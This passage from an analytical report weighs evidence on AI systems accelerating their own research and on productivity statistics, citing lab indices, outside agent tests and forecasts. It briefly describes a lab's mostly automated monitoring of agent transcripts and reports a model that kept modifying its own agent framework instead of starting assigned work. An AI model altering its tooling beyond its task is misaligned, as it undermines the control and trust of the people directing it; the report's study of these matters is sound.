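If the highest estimate is right, the survey's 9 per cent would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, while Kwa's figures would fall just short. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably isn't strong enough yet but is getting stronger. That is a fair reading of their central estimate, but two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

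### The dispute over computing power

AI agents also need chips to test their research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and 90 per cent to experiments and other runs that didn't produce a released model. If experiments and researchers are strong complements, a million extra agents would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Two members of Cunningham's team had earlier tried to measure how easily experiments and researchers can replace each other, but their results were inconclusive.

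The paper also estimates the strength of the loop from how laboratories spend their money. According to estimates from 2023, improving a model by one index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more agents. Multiplying this figure by the share of the research budget spent on running agents gives the extra research effort per point. If the true figure is 30 per cent, a laboratory would have to spend about half of its research budget on running agents to reach the threshold of 15 per cent. If it is 15 per cent, even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. No laboratory publishes this share, and the estimates are based on much older models, but the calculation suggests that a shift of spending towards agents would be an important warning sign.

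Another obstacle is that much past progress in software has helped large models more than small ones. In the extreme case, new algorithms would be useful only once the company had enough computing power to exploit them, so an explosion in software alone would stall. A counterargument is that researchers looked for methods that suit ever larger models because their computing power kept growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for and find different ones.

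The stock of chips can also grow, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. This strengthens the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues leave this effect out of their calibration, partly because it works more slowly than improvements in software.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most detailed measure of how much AI research is done by AI. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

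In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic produced these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work is risky.

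The index could go from almost nothing to a quarter in six months while research sped up only moderately, because it measures the agents' share of the work rather than the gain in speed. If researchers still do the 100 units of work a month they did before, and agents lead another 35 that nobody would otherwise have done, the agents' share is 35 out of 135, or 26 per cent. Research output has risen by 35 per cent if the extra units are as useful as the others, and by less if they are mostly low-priority experiments.

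The count of 30,000 agents is similarly hard to interpret. It is about ten times the few thousand people who develop frontier models worldwide, yet Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Perhaps each agent contributes much less than a researcher, or the agents repeat each other's work or spend their time waiting for experiments. The published figures don't include how many agents work together in groups, so they aren't enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

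Human attention limits the laboratories as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic called human code review its new bottleneck and a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Anthropic has largely automated the checking in its safety monitoring. One system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, other automated checks sort through them, and people receive about 50. Having people read one in 2,000 flagged transcripts might be acceptable for catching misbehaviour, but someone still has to judge whether the research is any good.

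OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's own data suggest that this intern needs a lot of supervision. Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that on tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed a person to step in.

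A success rate of 86 per cent is useful when someone runs one agent, but the failures become awkward to manage with twenty. If each of the twenty attempts four such tasks an hour, about eleven tasks an hour will fail or need help. An agent that has to complete ten of these tasks in a row by itself, with no way to recover from a failure, will succeed only 22 per cent of the time.

A chart from the same OpenAI report, reproduced by Willison, shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to around $600 in late August. That would buy four hours of human work a day at the $150 an hour used earlier for an engineer. Most of the rise came after late July, and Willison guesses that this was when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The rise suggests that researchers find the agents worth paying for, but spending doesn't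 measure how much research gets done, and researchers might use far more agents because management encourages it.

### Tests by outsiders

Independent tests are rarer, and their results are less favorable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on two research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they show that an agent can complete every practical step of a project without producing research that an expert would accept, a failure that tests of the code wouldn't catch.

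METR tested a much narrower task, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR used interviews with two of the main contributors and estimates by an AI model to calculate that each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then let six AI models work independently on a version that people had already heavily optimised, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4 per cent. The agents made only small contributions.

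This task is ideal for an agent in one respect, because the results can be checked by timing them. But contestants had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that can pick the low-hanging apples. If the comparison holds, adding more agents of the same ability would exhaust the easy improvements sooner, but the harder ones would require a better model. A large group of agents would then produce a burst of progress each time a better model came out, followed by a slowdown.

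### Whether AI progress has already sped up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei wants government regulation and a broader slowdown because of this prospect. Naam agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself, but argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

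That is a much larger gap than the one Cunningham and colleagues find. In their calculation, the loop would have a fifth to a tenth of the necessary strength if AI had multiplied research effort by about 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 index points, instead of by 4. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much one trusts laboratory staff's estimates of their own productivity. METR's first trial is a reason to side with Naam here, because developers thought AI was speeding them up while it slowed them down.

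Naam's other main argument is that AI does better on benchmarks than in real research. OpenAI's models reached 80 per cent success on internal research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and July's results were about the same as the average for the first seven months of the year. On METR's coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on tasks that would take a person about three hours. Naam extrapolates 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, about 44 times the OpenAI figure. He admits that the two sets of tasks are not comparable.

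The flat trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers tend to give a better agent harder work, including harder work of the same length. The success rate can therefore stay level while the agent improves. If Willison's guess is right, the data also stop at about the time the best model arrived.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a METR report on Anthropic's internal progress, which Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* discusses. METR is confident that the faster progress since late 2025 did not come from faster growth in training compute, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Because METR is an outside organisation that examined unpublished data, its conclusion is more valuable than a company's own announcement, but nobody else can check it. The 80 per cent is also only AI's share of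 the acceleration and doesn't measure how large the acceleration is. If progress had become 50 per cent faster, AI would account for 40 percentage points of that increase.

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the staff survey weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. The fourfold productivity gain also comes from a staff survey.

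The choice of index also matters. METR used Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, while Epoch AI's public version has risen quickly but steadily. On Anthropic's version, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of it. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above the trend. Todd had warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

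The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas add that each unit of progress now takes more resources than the last, and conclude from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. When ideas get harder to find, B is above zero, but progress can still accelerate if L is larger than B.

Dwarkesh Patel expects that kind of acceleration because AI research, like mathematics, has answers that a machine can check. He estimates that today's models work about 10 times as fast as people and that an automated researcher, working nights and weekends too, could do about 50 times as much each week. Such an increase in speed is worth more than the same increase in the number of agents, because fifty agents working in parallel may all try the same idea, whereas one agent working 50 times as fast can learn from each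 result before trying the next. The faster agent still has to wait for experiments, however, because its speed doesn't shorten a week-long training run.

Better data would narrow this dispute considerably. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. As an easy first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress if they doubled only their researchers, only their computing, or both. The first answer would give a rough value for L. Laboratories could also ask about doubling the number of agents, or test the effect by giving some teams twice as many.

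Even a real acceleration in AI research might not raise productivity elsewhere for some time. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, confined to tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding, mathematics and optimising algorithms. The acceleration could also stall within AI research itself. If agents made one part of training a model much faster, Amdahl's law implies that progress would then slow down until somebody found a way to speed up the other parts.

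## Surveys of firms and national productivity statistics

As of November 2026, American statistics show no productivity explosion. Output per hour is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but only at its average pace since 1947, and better technology accounts for little of the pickup. A large gain in a few teams or one small trade could easily go unnoticed in national figures, but an explosion across the whole economy would soon show up.

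### Output per hour

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per cent a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 2.0 |
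| 2024 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |
| Doubling in five years (an explosion) | 15 |

Recent productivity growth was highest in 2024, before Claude Code and Codex existed, and slowed as agents spread. Agents are therefore unlikely to have caused the pickup in growth. The slowdown doesn't show that they are useless, since many other things affect productivity.

Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent from the previous quarter, but single quarters are a poor guide to the trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported growth of 4.9 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, and two quarters later growth in the business sector was close to zero. The Bureau also revises its figures, and has just raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent.

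Some of the recent productivity growth may come from miscounted hours. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* explains that employers include unauthorised immigrants when they report their headcount to the Bureau, but often leave them out of the state insurance records that the Bureau later uses to correct its totals. If the corrected totals omit people who are still working, the Bureau undercounts hours and overstates output per hour.

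### More machines or better technology

Output per hour can rise just because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity excludes such gains, so it is a better guide to improvements in technology and methods. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version that also removes the effect of changes in utilisation, meaning how hard people work and how many hours a week machines run. If a factory meets a rush of orders by running its machines for ten hours a day instead of nine, output rises without any improvement in technology.

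The bank's economist Li (2026), in *SF FedViews*, compares three periods.

| Period | Output per hour, per cent a year | Total factor productivity, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Growth in output per hour has risen by one percentage point since the second period, but total factor productivity accounts for only 0.2 points of that increase. More capital and higher utilisation account for more than half of it. Companies have spent heavily on AI hardware and data centres, so AI may well have raised output per hour by adding capital, without yet making the economy more efficient.

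The most recent figures are weaker still. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series rose by 1.1 per cent before adjustment for utilisation and fell by 0.42 per cent after it. The fall presumably doesn't mean that technology got worse. The bank also calculated these figures before the September revision of the national accounts, which raised growth in output per hour by 0.2 percentage points in both 2024 and 2025. A revision of that size could bring the adjusted figure close to zero, but it could not turn the fall into rapid growth.

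If AI caused the pickup, the industries that use AI most should have contributed most. Li finds this pattern in professional services but not in information, finance or education. The official classification puts companies that write custom software under professional services, along with lawyers and accountants, and software publishers under information. So the industry data give weak and conflicting evidence on whether productivity rose in software.

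The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) supports a more hopeful reading. It uses a statistical model to estimate whether the economy is in a period of high or low productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the model puts the probability of a high-growth period at 57 per cent based on output per hour and 21 per cent based on total factor productivity. The bank's economists also ran the model on data only up to 1997, when a boom was already under way. The probabilities were again rising but inconclusive, and output per hour again gave the more optimistic signal.

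This is one precedent, and a rise in investment can also fail to raise productivity. Even a repeat of the 1990s would mean output per hour growing by about 3.3 per cent a year, less than a quarter of the rate needed for it to double in five years.

Economists' estimates of AI's own contribution are also modest. BMO Economics reports that the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, assumes that generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. In November 2025, Anthropic's researchers estimated that the AI models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, but a few months later they cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2. Both organisations were estimating future gains, not measuring what AI has added so far. The Congressional Budget Office's figure is too small to detect in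 the national data, and even Anthropic's original estimate would leave growth in output per hour at around 4 per cent a year.

### What companies report

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI in any part of their business. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share using it rose from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. (World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* gives 17 per cent for December, so the readings vary slightly.) At half a percentage point a month, the share would reach half in 2031. But a restaurant that drafts its menus with a chatbot and a bank with thousands of agents both count as users, so the share is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

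*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This is only weak evidence against a productivity explosion. The companies reporting an effect could be gaining far more than last year, and competition may force companies to pass their gains on to customers as lower prices, in which case productivity would rise but profits would not.

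Interviews give a better idea of what happens inside companies. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews by the company's economists at 58 businesses that use Claude. According to Inc. Russia, AI had increased the volume or quality of work in 55 per cent of about 300 uses, while 19 per cent had no tangible effect so far. In 6 per cent another stage of the work held back the result, in 5 per cent checking took up the time saved, and in 8 per cent the effect was unclear. The businesses were all Anthropic's customers, and the results are based on what people said rather than on company accounts.

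The interviewees' complaints fit the theory that verification is the bottleneck. They mentioned the amount of AI output to check 49 times and the need for expert review and testing 42 times, but regulation only 4 times. They also mentioned staff resistance 43 times. One company hoped to avoid 90 per cent of the hiring it had planned for processing applications. But its employees kept spending more than ten minutes checking each application when two would have been enough, so each employee handled about six an hour instead of thirty.

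Start-ups built around AI reported the largest gains in the interviews. Six of them estimated that they would need, on average, four times as many employees without it, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026). If they are right, their output per worker is four times what it would be without AI, though they spend part of the savings on computing. They are also the companies most likely to see large gains, and nobody can check how many people they would have hired without AI.

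Elsewhere, the effect is mostly that companies leave jobs unfilled. Two thirds of the 58 businesses said they were hiring less than they would without AI, but only two had eliminated a role and dismissed someone because of automation. Nine had cut outside contractors. Imas and colleagues expect roughly this order of events. A column in Infobae cites studies collected in their work, which found that employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by between 7.7 and 19 per cent and starting pay fell by 4.2 per cent. The column stresses that these are correlations. Such changes could be an early sign of a productivity gain, but they could equally mean that AI has become just cheap enough to replace beginners, in which case output barely changes.

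None of these surveys separates companies that run single agents from companies whose agents work in groups. A customer-service agent that answers one caller at a time and a group of agents that rewrites a program both count as "agents", so a rise in McKinsey's figure can't support the claim about multi-agent systems in particular.

Anthropic is the closest thing to a company-wide test. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Code per person, sales per representative and the number of contracts processed all rose, and individual employees produced more as they adopted new tools. But human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and staff began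 building tools to keep track of the agents. The six-to-one ratio counts agents on unrelated jobs as well as agents that cooperate, so it doesn't isolate the effect of coordination.

### Why a real gain could stay hidden

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* opens its discussion of AI with this remark. Productivity growth did pick up about eight years later, so the lack of a visible effect in 1987 did not mean that computers were useless.

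The usual explanation is that companies had to reorganise before they could benefit. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modelled this formally in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing to redesign the work around agents, and in the third year the company produces 130 units. Statisticians record output of 90, 90 and 130, because they mostly don't count the redesign as output. If they valued it at the ten units a year those employees would otherwise have produced, they would record 100, 100 and 130.

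Measured productivity therefore first falls by 10 per cent and then rises by 44 per cent, when the real gain was 30 per cent. Slow reorganisation delays the evidence of a gain, but it also makes the gain look larger and more sudden when it appears.

Something like this may be happening now. Fortune (2026) reports that executives perceive larger gains from AI than researchers can find in measures such as revenue, and that the Federal Reserve attributes the gap to "delayed output realizations". The executives could also be overestimating the gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

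Productivity statistics can also miss a gain because they rely on reported hours. One manager in Anthropic's interviews complained that his staff used the ten hours a week they saved with AI to walk their dogs. Someone who does a 40-hour job in 30 hours has become a third more productive, but if the employer still reports 40 hours, the official figure stays the same.

Software is especially hard to measure. Statisticians can try to adjust an app's price for better quality, but free programs have no price to adjust. When a bank writes software for its own use, national accountants value it mainly by what it cost to write, so if agents let the same programmers write ten times as much, the recorded value of their work would hardly change.

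These explanations could reasonably account for moderate gains going unmeasured for a few years, but not for an explosion going unmeasured. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment around computers would have made American total factor productivity 15.9 per cent higher by the end of 2017. That is a big correction, but it built up over decades and is far smaller than the 100 per cent rise in a five-year doubling. Ten hours of dog-walking can conceal a gain of a third, but not a tenfold one, because a worker has only so many hours in the week to hide. If the bank's new software serves more customers or replaces clerks, measured output per hour rises even if the accountants undervalue the software itself. If it does neither, the extra software may not have been worth much.

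### How large a gain in software would have to be

The remaining possible explanation for the lack of a clear surge in national statistics is that software is a small part of the economy. How large a gain in software could go unnoticed for this reason depends on how much national productivity growth would have to rise before people noticed. Since 2023, output per hour has grown about one percentage point a year faster than in the previous period, yet after three years the San Francisco Fed's model still gave roughly even odds of a shift to faster growth. An extra point a year for three years is therefore roughly the smallest increase that anyone would notice. An extra two points a year, slightly more than the increase during the 1990s boom, would be hard to dispute.

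The table shows how much software output would have to rise over three years to produce each result, if the supply of everything else stayed the same. It uses the two formulas from the earlier weak-link calculation, in which an elasticity of 0.5 means that software is useful mainly in combination with other things. Software's shares of the business sector are assumptions, because the true share depends on whether one counts the programmers inside banks and hospitals. The business sector is about 77 per cent of GDP, so a 5 per cent share here is about 4 per cent of GDP.

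| Software's share of business output | One extra point a year, elasticity 1 | One extra point, elasticity 0.5 | Two extra points, elasticity 1 | Two extra points, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.4 times | Impossible | 19.5 times | Impossible |
| 5% | 1.8 times | 2.4 times | 3.3 times | Impossible |
| 10% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |

If software's share is 5 per cent, its output would have to roughly double in three years to be even faintly detectable in the national figures. "Impossible" means no amount of software would be enough.

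A tenfold rise in productivity in two years, the standard for an explosion in software, would usually be visible in national statistics. If software were 5 per cent of the economy, the rise would add 5.9 points a year to growth, or 2.3 points at the lower elasticity. The effect would fall to 0.9 points a year, which could be mistaken for noise, only if software were both 2 per cent of the economy and strongly dependent on other inputs. The statistics are therefore reasonably good evidence that no such explosion has happened across the software industry.

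National productivity statistics can't rule out the smaller gains found among developers. The 30 per cent rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues measured would add only 1.3 per cent to total output at a share of 5 per cent, even if every developer in the country achieved it. If the 2.5-fold rise in pull requests were the true gain and equally widespread, it would add 4.7 per cent, or more than two percentage points a year over two years. No such increase appears in the data since 2024. The comparison is loose because many developers haven't adopted these tools, but it favours the lower figure.

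If national output per hour began growing at 15 per cent a year, the growth would probably be evident within two or three Bureau of Labor Statistics releases. Output per hour would rise in a single year by nearly as much as it has since the end of 2019, and quarterly noise and revisions of a fraction of a point could not obscure a rise that large.

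## Forecasts, and why a sudden jump is hard to predict

National statistics would show a productivity explosion only after it began, though soon after. Forecasters try to predict one mostly by extending past trends, but even if a trend continues exactly as expected, the range of work that agents can finish may change suddenly.

### From reliable steps to finished jobs

Suppose a job has 500 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete the job 0.7 per cent of the time (0.99^500). If its accuracy per step rises to 99.9 per cent, it will complete the job 61 per cent of the time. Someone who tested only single steps would see an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the agent had gone from nearly always failing at the whole job to succeeding more often than not.

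Agents do seem to fail in roughly this way. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), they often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

A group of agents could produce the same jump without a better model. If a second agent fixes nine in ten of the first one's mistakes, the error rate falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent, which again raises the chance of finishing from 0.7 to 61 per cent. But if every copy of the model overlooks the same 30 per cent of mistakes, the chance can't rise above 22 per cent, however many copies check the work.

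The table below assumes that the error rate halves every four months. Each halving doubles the length of job that an agent has a 50% chance of finishing. The last column averages over equal numbers of jobs with 5, 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 steps.

| Months from the start | Error rate per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps | Average of the five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
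| 0 | 1% | 61% | 0.7% | 0% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 78% | 8% | 0% | 37% |
| 8 | 0.25% | 88% | 29% | 0% | 43% |
| 12 | 0.13% | 94% | 54% | 0.2% | 49% |
| 16 | 0.06% | 97% | 73% | 4% | 55% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 98% | 86% | 21% | 61% |
| 24 | 0.016% | 99% | 92% | 46% | 67% |

A company whose jobs all have 500 steps would find agents almost useless at the start and fairly useful a year later. But the average over all jobs rises by about six percentage points every four months, without a jump. This depends on the mix of job lengths, and the change would be much more noticeable in an economy where most valuable jobs had about 500 steps.

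Companies also need different levels of reliability. For the same 500-step job, a company that can accept a 50 per cent success rate would start using agents after about a year, one that needs 90 per cent after about two, and one that needs 99 per cent after three. National output may rise gradually even when many people experience a sudden improvement, because they don't all experience it in the same year.

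In real work, agents' success seems to fall less steeply with task length than the formula predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November 2026 update, estimates that between March and October the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those of four to eight hours. If fatal mistakes came at a constant rate, both rises would mean that the rate had roughly halved in seven months. But the formula also implies that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, which would give 21 per cent for the longer tasks in October instead of 35. The difference is probably because agents recover from some of their mistakes. Success also varied by type of work, with rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the software that serves models to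 users.

### Limits of the time-horizon trend

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR gives the model many tasks, fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently it has doubled about every four months.

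The measurements become very uncertain for the best models because METR had few tasks long enough to be too hard for them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR (2026) introduced in January took a person eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at four months per doubling, so the chart could easily show a false jump or hide a real one.

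Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve and tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that reasonable alternative curves would cut recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent, and could double the horizon at which they succeed 80 per cent of the time. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

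Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that was improving steadily would appear to improve quickly through the first range and then slow down.

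METR has since addressed some of these problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a new set of evaluations. The set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Anyone who extends the coding trend to a whole research project assumes that judgement will improve at the same pace.

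The trend describes only single agents, which is its biggest limitation as evidence about multi-agent systems. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's statement that none of its original tasks involved interacting with other agents. A group of agents could therefore cross a coordination threshold without any unusual change in the chart.

Measuring groups directly would help, but data from below a threshold can't show how far away it is. Suppose a group produces 0.50 times as much as one agent with the same budget, and 0.60 times as much with the next generation of models. The generation after that measures either 0.67 or 0.69, a difference well within normal measurement error. If each gain is a constant fraction of the one before, a reading of 0.69 means that the group overtakes the single agent five generations later. A reading of 0.67 means that the group levels off at 0.83 times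 the single agent's output.

### What economists and AI forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports the views of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, collected between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms all software engineers, runs businesses as well as a highly competent chief executive, and controls robots that can do nearly all industrial work.

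The median economist expects the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year. The full paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compares this with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run. In the rapid scenario, the median forecast is still only 3.5 per cent. The economists' 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 in that scenario is 1.0 to 7.0 per cent, and the top of that range is less than half the 15 per cent a year needed to double output per hour in five years. They also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 to 55 per cent by 2050, which would make output per worker grow about half a percentage point a year faster than output per adult.

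These numbers are hard to reconcile with the scenario. If AI could run companies and do nearly all industrial work, Restrepo's and Cunningham's models would allow much faster growth, given enough computing power. The economists mentioned slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. These are good reasons to expect delays. But respondents may have found the scenario so unfamiliar that they stayed close to historical growth rates, and the institute didn't ask them what would happen if large groups of agents began to coordinate well.

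A separate expert panel run by the institute also gives late dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The panel sets a demanding standard for AGI, requiring a system to be better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

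The AI Futures Project expects much earlier dates. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, an AI company has a system by March 2027 that programs better than its best engineers. The company runs 200,000 copies at once, but other bottlenecks limit the speedup in its research to about four times. In February 2026 the group judged that progress had been about two thirds as fast as it had expected, and it moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer.

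In November they moved their dates earlier again, after METR published its study of Anthropic. The company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with the project's new dates in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks there is a little under a 50 per cent chance that an AI system able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027, which implies that the project puts the chance at 50 per cent or more. Automating research includes writing the code, so the project's forecast would also mean at least an even chance of an automated coder, a system that could replace a company's whole programming staff, by the end of 2027.

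Within nine months, the same forecasters moved their dates back by years and then forward by years. They were right to respond to new evidence, but forecasts that change this much are a poor guide to a particular year.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Experts have often underestimated progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that its median expert was substantially underestimating this progress. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest a larger effect. But according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's full range for the company's acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times, and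 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing.

Mowshowitz considers this result several months ahead of *AI 2027*. On real tasks, however, agents are far behind the scenario. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that the scenario's figures are over 100 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows a program can be up to ten times as fast. But that can't explain a hundredfold difference, and Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October.

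In a post on the forum LessWrong, the user enterthewoods expected multi-agent systems to improve faster than the models inside them, because better models also cooperate better. The user gave an 80 per cent chance of "fully automated coding 'teams' by the end of 2026".

On 29 September 2026 the author added that "this belief turned out to be quite accurate", but that it no longer seemed to imply short timelines (an early arrival of very capable AI). The note appears directly above the argument about cooperation, which ends by expecting "shorter timelines", so "this belief" probably means that groups would improve faster than models. The author didn't claim that the 80 per cent prediction, which still had three months left, had come true.

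Whether the prediction comes true depends on what counts as a fully automated team, which enterthewoods didn't define. The Bun port came fairly close to full automation on one well-specified project, although Sumner supervised it throughout. If the phrase means teams that do a company's ordinary programming without help, the prediction will almost certainly fail, since OpenAI's agents complete only about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks alone. One failure wouldn't discredit the forecaster, because predictions made with 80 per cent confidence should fail one time in five.

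Yegge's forecast for Gas Town has already failed. In *The Future of Coding Agents*, he expected it to become more stable over 2026 as models got smarter, even if he did nothing to improve it. In a passage that Willison quoted in August, Yegge says that it worked brilliantly up to Opus 4.6 but "fell apart at the seams" with Opus 4.7, which kept trying to adjust Gas Town itself instead of starting real work. A newer model made this group of agents worse, and another could just as unexpectedly make a group better. Neither change would be easy to predict from the model's test scores.

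### How often technologies jump

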